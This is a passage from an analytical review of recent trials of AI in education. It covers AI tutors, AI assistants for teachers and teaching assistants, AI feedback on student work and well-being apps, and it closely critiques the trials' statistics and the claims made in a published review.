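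Students used this tutor more actively than the others used Khanmigo. Among those who had the AI and the three-in-a-row rule, 42% typed at least one substantive message about math. On average, they asked twice for help getting started and had about two step-by-step walkthroughs. But this was a single supervised lesson with a new program, and interest might fade over a school year.

The AI slowed students down, as the table shows. Its figures are the average for students with neither the AI nor the rule, adjusted by the estimated effects. The first two columns of results cover the first of two exercises. The last column gives the share of questions on the practiced topic that students got right a week later, without AI.

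| Group | Problems completed | Minutes spent | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, free to move on | 5.2 | 9.0 | 39% |
| AI, free to move on | 4.2 | 10.6 | 37% |
| No AI, three in a row required | 9.8 | 15.7 | 37% |
| AI, three in a row required | 6.9 | 16.9 | 39% |

Some of the extra time seems to have been useful. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with AI got the next problem right after 40% of their mistakes, compared with 32% for students without it. They also needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the AI also prevented some mistakes, and the remaining ones may have been of a different kind.

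The test a week later had only four questions, two on the topic the student had practiced and two on another. The most encouraging result is for the single question that matched the first exercise. Under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of students with AI got it right, compared with 37.0% of those without. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15.

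The broader measure subtracts each student's score on the unpracticed topic from their score on the practiced one. Under the rule, AI raised this difference by 0.026 of a question, though the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. The trial could have missed a small benefit because the test was so short.

Walker and colleagues report "a significant gain on practiced material" under the three-in-a-row rule in their main text. They are more careful in their summary table, where they report an improvement on one practiced question but not on the broader measure. In neither place do they say that the improvement on that question falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

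The reviewers may have been thinking of another result, which is significant. On the two practiced questions together, AI had a more favorable effect with the rule than without it. But this is partly because students with AI and no rule scored slightly lower than students with neither. As the table shows, students with both the AI and the rule did no better than students with neither, despite spending nearly twice as long on the first exercise. The trial therefore gives schools little reason to expect that adding both to ordinary practice software will increase learning.

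The rule alone didn't raise students' scores a week later either, though it increased the share who got three answers in a row right in the first exercise from 30% to 58%. Some students may have got three in a row by guessing or by repeating a method they soon forgot.

### The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

A trial normally compares all the students who had access to a tool with all those who didn't, whether or not they used it. This gives the effect of offering the tool, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it:

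effect of offering = share of students who use the tool × average gain among users

Suppose a school gives 100 students an AI tutor. Ten use it and gain 0.30 SD each, while the other 90 gain nothing. The average gain is 10 × 0.30 ÷ 100, or 0.03 SD. Someone who saw only that average could miss that the tutor works well for the few who use it. Low use also makes a benefit much harder to detect, since a trial needs about 100 times as many students to find an effect one-tenth the size.

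Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading in the reading trials too, because the children who used the program already had higher scores and were less likely to receive special education.

Researchers can instead divide the effect of offering a tool by the share of students who used it. In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, the gain across all students in the chosen grades was 0.084 SD, and 61% were taking part in the remedial sessions at any given time. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

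The calculation assumes that students who weren't taking part gained nothing, but many of them had attended sessions earlier and left because their math improved. If they kept some of the benefit, the estimate of 0.14 is too high. The estimate is also for attending sessions with Khan Academy, so it doesn't measure how much students would gain from talking to Khanmigo more.

The effect of offering a tool is usually the better guide for a district deciding whether to buy it, as long as the district's students are likely to use it about as much as the students in the trial did. The effect of using the tool matters more to a teacher who can make sure students use it.

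### Is the product or the school to blame?

Low use could mean that the tutor is dull or badly designed. The Khanmigo trial supports this explanation, because most students didn't ask for help even though they had regular sessions, a teacher in the room and the tutor on their screens. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students sent messages. Khan later told Chalkbeat that the results showed "how much motivation matters". Khan Academy has since redesigned the program to make Khanmigo part of the practice, but the change came too late for the trial to test.

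The other explanation is that schools didn't introduce the tools well. In the school-day reading trial, children without a human tutor used the same program for an average of 18 minutes a week at one school and 3 minutes at the other. Product design can't explain that gap, though its exact size means little because the first school had only 13 such children. Schools may also have good reasons to limit use. One district official told LA School Report that the district was trying to reduce screen time and wanted human teachers to provide any extra help.

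In a larger study of 181,000 students with access to a math program, 41% never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use, according to the National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*. Some of that 57% may reflect which students attend which schools rather than how schools introduced the program.

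Both explanations seem partly right, but for different kinds of use. Schools strongly influence whether students log on, as the 30 minutes of weekly practice in the Khanmigo trial suggests. Once students are working, the tutor's design probably matters more. NUMI gave help automatically after mistakes, so students interacted with it without having to ask. No trial has yet compared both kinds of tutor among similar students for a whole year, so it is uncertain how much of the difference came from the design.

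### Stanford's advice on human tutors

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* is a guide to tutoring for schools, written by SCALE staff including Agnew and Loeb. It arrives as several states prepare or run AI tutoring pilots, according to K-12 Dive. The guide divides tutoring into four kinds by how much human contact students have:

| Kind of tutoring | Stanford's view of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A human tutor | Strong evidence that it is highly effective |
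| A human tutor with AI assistance | Early evidence; may work as well or better |
| An AI tutor with human support | Early evidence; results depend on how schools carry it out |
| An AI tutor alone | Effectiveness unknown |

The National Student Support Accelerator's one-page summary *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026) advises schools to favor AI that supports human tutors over AI that replaces them. The main evidence for AI that assists tutors is the Tutor CoPilot trial, in which human tutors still did the teaching.

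Preferring human tutors is reasonable because they have been studied much more. The evidence against AI tutors working alone is thinner and relies heavily on the two reading trials, which used a single program and had no group without AI. "Unknown" is therefore a fair description of their effectiveness, but it doesn't mean they are ineffective.

The guide also applies a standard from human tutoring, 90 minutes a week, to AI tutors. None of these trials tested that threshold. In the Khanmigo trial, math scores rose with about 30 minutes of practice a week, although the AI may have contributed little to the gain. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs roughly $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. Even a small gain could be worthwhile at that price, if schools can get students to practice regularly.

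## What happens when AI helps teachers plan lessons and give feedback?

When teachers use AI, it can affect a whole class even if no student uses it. ChatGPT saved science teachers in England planning time, and AI drafts led teaching assistants at two American universities to write more comments on students' work. It is much less clear that students learn more as a result. In Turkey, students whose teachers had an AI assistant became less motivated, and some did worse on exams.

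### Saving time on planning

The main evidence on planning time is still the trial in England by Roy and colleagues, which was included in the March review. The trial ran for ten weeks at 68 schools and covered lessons for students aged 11 to 13. Teachers using ChatGPT saved 25 minutes a week, or 31%, which implies that preparation took about 81 minutes a week without it and 56 with it. According to Walker and colleagues, teachers used ChatGPT mainly to write questions and quizzes.

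The experts who detected no loss of quality were judging lesson materials. An accurate, well-organized worksheet can still bore students, so researchers also need to survey or test them.

### An AI assistant for teachers in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, describes an experiment with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 at a private school chain in Turkey. In spring 2025, the researchers randomly chose some teachers to receive a chatbot based on GPT-4o and customized to the national curriculum. The others taught as usual. Kirschner writes in *Efficient ≠ Good*, a critical essay on AI in teaching, that some teachers with the chatbot also got weekly reminders of how much they had used it.

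The results differed by outcome and by teacher:

- **Motivation** fell by 0.11 SD. Students found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important.
- **Confidence** also fell on average, but the evidence for this is weaker. Walker and colleagues call the fall "marginal" in their conclusion and report it without that qualification in their summary.
- **Exam scores** did not change significantly on average.
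- **Students of lower-performing teachers** scored 0.129 SD lower on exams, and their confidence fell by 0.183 SD.

These effects are small. A loss of 0.11 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and a loss of 0.129 SD to about the 45th. But the students saw no benefit that offset the loss, at least on average.

Kirschner reports that about two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the chatbot were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Far fewer were about how to teach, such as how to deal with a common misconception. The median conversation had only two messages from the teacher. Sungu and colleagues infer that teachers were handing work to the AI and accepting the results with little revision. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of others but doesn't bear all the consequences. A teacher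 who delegates preparation saves effort, but the quality of the lesson affects the students.

However, a short conversation is weak evidence of how teachers used the result, because they may have copied the text into a document and rewritten it there. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that the researchers neither observed lessons nor analyzed the AI-generated materials. Sungu suggested to Barshay that teachers who rely on AI-generated material lose their "personal voice", which makes lessons more uniform and more boring. That would fit the fall in motivation, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

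The other teachers could also use AI tools of their own, so the trial measures the effect of offering this particular assistant, not the effect of teaching with AI versus without it. If AI-generated materials do make lessons duller, a comparison with teachers who used no AI might show a larger loss.

Motivation fell more among students of teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial. This is a little surprising, since a new chatbot should change less for a teacher who already has one. Perhaps these teachers used the new chatbot most. During the trial, they also became more pessimistic about whether AI helps students learn, while teachers who had used AI less became more optimistic.

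Barshay reports that the researchers identified the lower-performing teachers by their students' marks before the trial. Low marks can result from weak teaching or weaker students, so the harm may have depended on the students as much as on the teacher.

The exams were also too easy for some students, who scored near the maximum. Their scores had little room to rise, and might not have shown a loss if they knew more than the exams tested. If these students were mostly in the classes of higher-performing teachers, the exams would have been worse at detecting any effect there. Kirschner reports no reliable harm in those classes and perhaps a small benefit.

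### Did students lose motivation because they knew about the AI?

Some press coverage suggests that the students knew their teachers had used AI. Chalkbeat's article on the November review circulated under the title *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026), with a summary that linked the loss of motivation to this knowledge.

But Walker and colleagues report that nobody told the students in the Turkish trial about the AI. Some may have guessed, but the trial didn't compare students who knew with students who didn't, so it gives schools no reason to think that secrecy would help. If the lessons got worse, hiding the AI would not improve them.

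### Why did weaker tutors benefit from AI?

Tutor CoPilot, the tool from the March review that suggests replies to human tutors, had the opposite result from the Turkish one. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it with a company whose tutors teach math by text chat. Loeb, who co-wrote the November review, also worked on this trial.

When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button for help:

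1. The software replaces the names of the student and tutor and sends part of the conversation to a language model.
2. The model follows instructions based on how experienced teachers reason about such mistakes. The researchers had recorded these teachers thinking aloud.
3. The tutor sees three possible replies, and can edit one, ask for new ones or choose a different strategy, such as asking the student to explain an answer.

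The students never see the tool, and the tutor decides what to send.

The trial's researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors, but their results cover the 783 who went on to tutor students, and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. Walker and colleagues give the sample as 900 tutors and 1,800 students. Over seven weeks in spring 2024, the share of sessions in which students passed a short quiz on the lesson rose from 62% to 66%. It rose from 56% to 65% with lower-rated tutors and from 61% to 68% with the least experienced.

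Walker and colleagues also report that the tool improved mastery by "4–14 percentage points". Four points is the effect of offering the tool, and 14 is the estimated effect of using it. Dividing 4 by 14 suggests tutors used it in fewer than a third of their sessions.

| | Tutor CoPilot | Teaching assistant in Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI mostly wrote | Short replies to a student's mistake | Lecture notes, homework and exams |
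| Who counted as weaker | Tutors with low ratings from observed sessions | Teachers whose students had low marks |
| How researchers measured learning | Quiz on the lesson | Standardized exams from outside the school |
| Effect among students of weaker educators | Pass rate 9 percentage points higher | Scores 0.129 SD lower |

Walker and colleagues suggest that the two tools may have required different amounts of expertise. A tutor can read a two-sentence reply and quickly see whether it makes sense. Judging lecture notes is harder, because the teacher has to consider what the class already knows, what it will misunderstand and what should come next. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treated the AI's material as a first draft while weaker ones used it unchanged.

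The AI also replaced different things. Tutors at this company often sent scripted replies such as "Please try again", which a sensible suggestion could easily improve on. In Turkey, the AI's materials probably replaced some that teachers would have prepared themselves. Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand the subject and their students through this preparation. If so, teachers could lose some of that understanding even when the AI's worksheet is as good as their own.

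The evidence of how Tutor CoPilot worked is better, because Wang and colleagues had the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask students to explain their thinking and about 10% less likely to give generic praise. In interviews, some complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the grade and needed simplifying, so at least some tutors adapted what the AI wrote.

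The two trials may also conflict less than they seem to. Tutor CoPilot improved results on quizzes about the lesson, but Wang and colleagues found no significant gain on an end-of-year math test. That test was a poor measure of the tool's effect because most students moved between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. The researchers estimate that a full year of tutoring with the tool might add 0.024 SD. That gain is tiny, but the tool is also very cheap, at about $20 per tutor per year.

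The difference in task is the most convincing explanation, but it is an inference from two trials that differ in almost every way. Researchers could test it by giving similar teachers the same AI model and having one group use it to write materials and another use it to get comments on materials they had written themselves.

### More comments from teaching assistants

Giving feedback is more like tutoring than lesson planning is, because the AI responds to one piece of student work and a person can check its suggestion against that work. Two of the new trials tested AI-assisted feedback with teaching assistants, the students who do much of the grading in large American university courses.

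*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied a machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 participating students. The assistants had to grade every answer but could choose whether to comment. For a random half of the answers, software showed them an AI-written comment after they had graded the answer. They could send, edit or ignore it.

Assistants commented on 32% of answers when they saw an AI draft and 22% when they didn't. For answers with mistakes, where comments matter most, they commented on 84% with a draft and 65% without one. Students rated the two groups' comments almost equally useful, averaging 3.48 and 3.47 out of 5. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which group each came from. They preferred the AI group's comment in 65 pairs, usually by a small margin and because it was more specific,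 and preferred the other comment in four.

The drafts did not save time. Walker and colleagues write in their summary that educators with AI drafts or suggestions gave more and better feedback "without spending more time on the task", but Mahinpei and colleagues found that drafts added an average of 10.6 seconds per answer. The true average is plausibly between 2 and 19 seconds. Much of the increase comes from the third assignment, where a few very long pauses may have inflated the average. On the other three assignments, drafts added about six seconds per answer.

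An average of 10.6 seconds adds up to about four hours of extra work for all 11 assistants over the semester, or a little over a minute and a half for each additional comment. That may be a good use of their time, but a university has little reason to expect the drafts to reduce its grading costs.

The assistants also lost interest as the semester went on.

| Assignment | Answers with a comment, no AI draft | Answers with a comment, AI draft shown | Comments that used the draft |
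|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 18% | 25% | 78% |
| Third | 24% | 36% | 43% |
| Fourth | 8% | 21% | 34% |

The drafts increased commenting on every assignment, but by the end, assistants with drafts commented half as often as assistants without them had at the start. One assistant said they stopped reading the drafts late in the semester and just graded. The message announcing each draft may also have worked partly as a reminder to comment, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the draft itself. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test whether students learned from the additional comments.

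### Better revisions without better test scores

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) did test learning, in a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students wrote two essays during the semester and revised each draft after getting comments from one of 11 teaching assistants. The researchers randomly chose which assistants would get AI suggestions for the first essay, and switched the groups for the second.

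For each grading criterion in turn, the software looked for relevant sentences in the essay, assessed whether the student had met the criterion and suggested a comment, usually a question that didn't reveal the answer. For a student who had considered only how a tax affects buyers, it suggested asking who bears the burden of the tax. Students saw only the comments that assistants added. Assistants without AI suggestions had the same criteria and a collection of comments from earlier semesters.

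With AI suggestions, assistants wrote an average of 10.5 comments on drafts of the first essay and 15.1 on drafts of the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without them. Grading took about as long either way, so the claim that AI didn't take more time is correct for this trial. The assistants also checked the AI's output and overruled about 11% of its judgments on whether a student had met a criterion.

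Students who received the AI-assisted comments raised their average score from 47% on the draft to 69% on the final version, while the other students went from 50% to 67%. With draft quality and other differences taken into account, the AI-assisted comments raised final scores by about 5 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues report the 5-point gain as an effect of 0.50 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That estimate seems too large. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the gain is about 0.3 SD, which would move a student to about the 62nd percentile. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the gain by the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments.

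The scoring may also have favored the AI group. Lu and colleagues graded the essays with GPT-4o, using the same process that judged the drafts for the assistants. If that process wrongly marked a criterion as unmet, a student in the AI group was more likely to get a comment about it and then credit for a change that a human grader would not have required. A human expert who graded 60 of the essays agreed with 85% of GPT-4o's judgments, so the scores are reasonable overall, but the other 15% could still be biased toward the AI group.

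The day after the final version was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the economics in the essay. Those who had received AI-assisted comments averaged 59% and the others 56%, but this gap is misleading because the two groups' scores came from different mixes of two quizzes. The second quiz, on which scores were about 35 points lower, made up 59% of the scores in the group without AI but only 49% in the AI group. That difference alone would produce a gap of about three points.

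In the researchers' main analysis, which adjusts for quiz difficulty, the AI group scored 0.7 points lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. This analysis has a different weakness. It compares students whose final essays were equally good, so it would miss any learning that came from AI-assisted comments leading students to write better essays. That benefit would be small, since an essay score 5 points higher went with a quiz score only about half a point higher, which would roughly cancel the 0.7-point deficit.

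Better comments therefore led to better essays, but the trial did not show that they improved students' knowledge of economics. A student can answer a comment by fixing one paragraph and soon forget the point. Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each idea. Their trial could also provide a more demanding test by comparing whether students who got AI-assisted comments on the first essay wrote a better first draft of the second.

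### AI feedback compared with teachers' feedback

Schools could also let AI comment on students' work directly. Walker and colleagues conclude that students who get AI feedback can do "as well as or better than" those who get feedback from educators. Two new trials compared AI feedback with educator feedback, and neither found a significant difference in learning or performance.

The more relevant study for schools, by Meyer and colleagues, involved 391 students in grades 10 and 11 in Germany. The students wrote essays in English and received comments from either their teachers or GPT-4. The AI's comments came either immediately or after the same delay as the teachers' comments. Walker and colleagues report no significant differences in the quality of the revisions or in the students' later writing. Students found immediate AI comments more useful and motivating, but they didn't spend longer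 revising or change more of their text.

If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 130 students, and a difference of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation would not have been statistically significant. Teachers' comments could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the AI's. In an earlier trial with 459 German tenth graders, students who got AI comments revised more than students who got none. Together, the two trials suggest that AI feedback is useful when students would otherwise get none, which is often the case for a first draft.

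In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 197 American college students through Prolific for a one-hour online lesson on combining words and pictures in teaching. After each practice question, one group got comments from GPT-5 on their own answers, along with a relevant slide and optional audio. The other group got comments that educators had written in advance, and saw the same comment if they retried the question.

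Both groups improved, and their final scores did not differ significantly. The title and the review's table call the learning gains "equivalent". To show equivalence, researchers would have to set the largest difference they consider unimportant and then show that the true difference is smaller. In this trial, a gap of less than roughly 0.3 SD would not have been significant.

The trial also provides little evidence about how AI compares with a teacher who reads a student's answer, because the educators' comments were fixed. That makes the lack of a clear gain more surprising, since responding to each student's own answer is the main advantage AI feedback is supposed to have. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their system is 2.8 times as time-efficient as writing comments by hand, but they did not time anyone. They got this figure by dividing the 985 words in the educators' comments by the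 356 words in the AI's instructions.

The best evidence that automated comments improve students' later work comes from the older Brazilian trial, which included about 19,000 public school students. A year of comments from software that predates ChatGPT raised essay scores. Adding human graders did not raise scores further, although students thought the human feedback was better. The program gave students repeated practice over a school year, which neither the German nor the Michigan trial did.

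### Summaries of students' progress

AI can also help teachers see which students are falling behind. Lim and colleagues tested this with 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, an online platform for schoolwork. For eight weeks, all of the teachers could see the usual reports on their students' assignments. Some could also request an AI summary that listed common gaps in knowledge, students who might need help and concepts to review.

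Students whose teachers had access to the summaries started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not significantly improve, according to Walker and colleagues. It is unclear why the students did more work, because the summaries had no significant effect on what teachers did on the platform. Teachers may have reminded students in person, which the platform would not record.

An older Korean trial had a better result, with home tutors who received weekly AI-generated reports for 12 weeks improving their students' academic performance. A home tutor with a report on one child can spend the next session on whatever that child found hard, but a classroom teacher who learns that six students are stuck on fractions has to find time to help them while teaching everyone else. The summaries may have helped teachers see who had not done the work without helping them teach those students.

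## How does AI affect students' experience, trust and well-being?

Students often enjoy learning with AI more than learning without it, but they don't always learn more. Walker and colleagues base this conclusion on trials that measured both students' opinions and their test scores. The evidence on trust and well-being is newer and weaker, and the trials behind it included only university students and other adults.

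### More enjoyment, but not clearly more learning

*AI-Supported Data Analysis Boosts Student Motivation and Reduces Stress in Physics Education* (Henze, Lademann and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 student teachers at the University of Cologne as they analyzed measurements from pendulum experiments. Half used Excel, and the others used ExperiMentor, a chatbot based on GPT-4o that gave hints and asked questions but avoided complete solutions.

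Everyone answered 18 questions before and after the session. According to an earlier version by Henze, Bresges and Becker-Genschow (2024), the chatbot group's average rose from 7.6 to 9.9 correct answers and the Excel group's from 7.7 to 9.0, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. The groups differed much more clearly in mood. On a scale from 0 to 3, students with the chatbot rated their stress, frustration and uncertainty at 0.64 on average, compared with 1.56 for those with Excel. The chatbot group also had more fun and felt more motivated.

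The chatbot group improved by about one question more than the other group. With only 25 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of that size, so these results don't show that the two methods teach equally well.

The students with Excel also weren't allowed to look for help beyond the program and the task sheets, so they may have been more stressed because they had less help. An older study of 273 German ninth graders by Becker and colleagues supports this explanation. Walker and colleagues report that students who solved a physics problem with a chatbot felt more enjoyment and hope than those with a digital textbook page, but so did students who got hints in stages without a chatbot. Some of what students like about AI may just be getting help when they are stuck.

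Easier work isn't always more enjoyable. In a small programming study by Gardella and colleagues, GitHub Copilot reduced students' workload, but according to the review's own table, they had more positive emotional experiences with a human partner. Walker and colleagues still cite the study as a case where AI improved students' experience.

Enjoyment and learning can also rise together. Contractor and Reyes found that students at Middlebury who had AI enjoyed learning more and scored higher on tests. Whether students liked a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether they learned from it.

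### Why students misjudge what helps them learn

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, provides the best evidence that students can prefer the less effective method. It reports the English trial of chatbots and note-taking covered in the March review. Students aged 14 and 15 from seven schools studied two short history texts, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each.

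Every student studied one text using only a chatbot. For the other text, one group took notes and a second group took notes and used the chatbot. Three days later, they all took a surprise test. The table shows the results for the 344 students in the analysis and the preferences students gave right after studying.

| | Chatbot alone | Notes alone | Chatbot alone | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
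| Group | First | First | Second | Second |
| Remembering facts, out of 20 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension, out of 12 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Students who preferred it | 42% | 27% | 16% | 51% |

The remaining students had no preference or weren't sure. Kreijkes and colleagues write in their summary that most students preferred the chatbot to notes, but only 42% did. Walker and colleagues also leave out the preferences of the second group, in which only 16% preferred the chatbot alone and about half preferred to have notes as well.

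Students in the first group nevertheless rated the chatbot, incorrectly, as more helpful than notes for understanding and learning. They also found it easier and said they had put in less effort.

This is a common mistake because students have to judge a study method mainly by how it feels. A chatbot's explanation is easy to follow while it is on the screen, and following it feels like learning. Taking notes feels slower because students have to decide what matters and put it in their own words. That effort is one of the desirable difficulties described earlier, so its benefit appears only later.

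Students also can't see how well they would have done with another method. Middlebury students who had no AI greatly overestimated how much it would have helped them. But students don't always confuse enjoyment with learning. In Cologne, the chatbot group had more fun than the Excel group but didn't report learning significantly more.

The English trial may understate what a chatbot can do. The students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and they had much more practice at taking notes than at studying with AI. The test also covered only the two texts, but many students had asked the chatbot about related topics, such as Nelson Mandela's life.

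Students who took notes while using the chatbot may have had weaker results because about a quarter of them copied most of their notes from it, which removed much of the effort that makes notes useful. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students first use the chatbot to clarify a text and then take notes without it, but they didn't test this.

### Trusting AI less after answering first

Only six of the English students' 4,929 messages questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted. Teachers might therefore want ways to make students more careful about what it tells them.

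For *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) randomly assigned students in an American undergraduate data visualization course to one of three sets of instructions for using AI in class. One group had to work out an answer before consulting the AI. Another could use the AI at any time but had to check its output against course materials. The third could use it freely.

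The 42 students who completed all three surveys rated how credible they found the AI, including how willing they were to rely on it. At the end of the course, the average rating, adjusted for starting views, was 5.65 among students who answered first, 6.22 among those who had to check and 6.60 among those with no restrictions. Only the difference between the students who answered first and those with no restrictions was statistically significant.

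The researchers deliberately chose a weak AI model, which Walker and colleagues do not mention. It was small enough to run on a student's laptop and made frequent mistakes, so lower trust was probably justified. With a much more accurate model, the same distrust could lead students to reject good answers.

The study also measured only what students said about AI, not whether those who answered first checked more of the AI's claims, caught more of its mistakes or learned more. Their instructions had presented AI as a secondary resource all semester, so some may simply have repeated that message in the survey. A better test would put known errors into the AI's answers and count how many each group found.

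### Does it matter who seems to have written the feedback?

Trust could also affect how hard students work. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) studied 148 adults from Prolific who took an online tutorial on making pictures with computer code. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told one group that it came from a human teaching assistant. That group waited 60 seconds for each set of comments. Two other groups knew the comments came from AI and waited either 5 or 60 seconds.

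The main comparison was between the two groups that waited 60 seconds. People who believed a human had written their comments spent 28% longer on the tasks than people who knew AI had. If the label made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1.3% of the time. That would normally count as statistically significant, but Morris and Maes had measured five kinds of behavior, including time, code length and code complexity, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

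Each extra measure is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% risk on each of five unrelated measures, the risk of at least one false alarm is much higher:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, or 23%

A common solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of measures. With five measures, the threshold falls from 5% to 1%, so the result of 1.3% narrowly misses it. The correction is a little too strict here because some of the measures overlap. For instance, people who spend longer on a task also tend to have its window open for longer.

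A more serious problem is that 23 of the 50 people told their feedback came from a human didn't believe it, and the main comparison leaves them out. They spent less time on the tasks and wrote simpler code than people who knew their feedback came from AI. Judging by the reported effect sizes, all 50 together worked for about as long, on average, as the AI group. The human label therefore seems to have had little effect on average, even before any correction.

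Doubt may have made people less interested, but people who were already less interested may also have been more suspicious. The two groups had similar experience with AI and similar opinions of it beforehand, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Morris and Maes suggest that it is safer to label AI feedback as AI-written when students might not believe it came from a person. That could apply to teachers who send AI-written comments under their own names, although students have more reason to believe a teacher they know than a stranger online.

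Walker and colleagues discuss this result alongside the Turkish trial in which students lost motivation after their teachers received an AI assistant. The Turkish students saw no label, so neither trial strongly supports the other.

The waiting time had a clearer effect. Among people who knew the feedback was from AI, those who waited 60 seconds wrote more complex code than those who waited five, and the difference passes the stricter threshold. The pause may have given them time to think. But the complexity score counted features such as shapes, colors and loops, so it measured how elaborate the pictures were rather than how much people learned. In the German trial of essay feedback, delaying the AI's comments made no significant difference to students' writing.

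### Apps and companions for well-being

Two of the new trials tested AI built to help students feel better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 486 undergraduates at three American colleges and universities in fall 2024. About half were given access to Flourish, an app in which a chatbot asks students how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked this group to use the app at least two days a week for six weeks. The others did not get it during the trial.

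Resilience and a sense of belonging on campus increased more among students with the app than in the other group, and loneliness fell more. Students with the app also maintained their mindfulness and general well-being, which declined in the other group. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

Judging by the reported coefficients, resilience and belonging improved by only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. One reason the gains were small may be that just 43% of students with the app used it throughout the trial as often as the researchers had asked.

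Cachia and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of measures. They had eight main measures of well-being, so the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.6%. None of the overall gains would pass, since even the strongest would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Walker and colleagues apply different standards to the two trials. They say that the effect of Morris and Maes's human label was not significant after correction, but they report the gains from Flourish without mentioning that those results were uncorrected.

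Still, six of the eight measures favored the app by the ordinary standard, which would be unusual if the app had no effect. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Students knew they had received a well-being app and rated their own well-being, so some may have answered more positively because they expected to feel better. Comparing Flourish with a similar app without AI would help separate the effect of these expectations from the effect of the AI.

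Three of the six researchers also had a financial interest in the result. Two work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and the third advises it and owns shares in it. The three without such ties led the recruitment and data collection, and the data are public.

The second trial, by Chan and colleagues, had a better comparison. According to Walker and colleagues, 134 university students spent 14 days either discussing their social problems with an AI companion or writing about them in a journal. One companion was affirming, another asked empathetic questions and a third offered general support. Students who used any of the three became more confident in social situations. The affirming companion increased positive feelings most, and the one that asked questions reduced negative feelings most.

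The trial had four groups of about 33 students each, so only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more would be statistically significant. This makes it too small to show reliably which style of companion is best.

Neither trial included schoolchildren or followed students for longer than six weeks, but some teenagers already use AI for emotional or mental health support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for this.

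The results may not apply to the companions these teenagers use, either, because Flourish encourages people to spend time with others, while an ordinary companion could replace that time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Lonely people may also be more likely to turn to a companion, which could explain part of this link.

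For homework chatbots, the closest school-based evidence is the small Taiwanese trial of ChatGPT's Study Mode, in which tenth graders reported more confidence in their abilities and more engagement with their science lessons. The trial doesn't show whether regular use of AI for schoolwork makes children more or less lonely, or changes how often they ask a classmate or teacher for help.

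## How strong is the evidence, and how does it compare with other reviews?

The 52 papers are better evidence than the dozens of published meta-analyses that report large learning gains from AI. SCALE's researchers rejected most of the studies they read and didn't average results that measure different things. But most of the trials they kept are too small to detect modest gains, few tested what students remembered more than a week later, and several of the best results from schools are for companies' own products.

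### How large an effect can a small trial detect?

Two groups of students always differ a little by chance, and small groups differ more than large ones. For a trial that randomly splits N students into two equal groups, a simple rule gives the smallest true effect it is likely to detect:

smallest detectable effect = 5.6 ÷ √N, in standard deviations

The rule has three steps:

1. The typical chance error in the gap between the groups is 2 ÷ √N.
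2. A gap has to be about 1.96 times that error to be statistically significant. A true effect of exactly this size would pass only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it.
3. For an 80% chance of passing, the usual target when researchers plan a trial, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the error, and 2.8 × 2 is 5.6.

| Students | Smallest detectable effect | Example of a study this size |
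|---|---|---|
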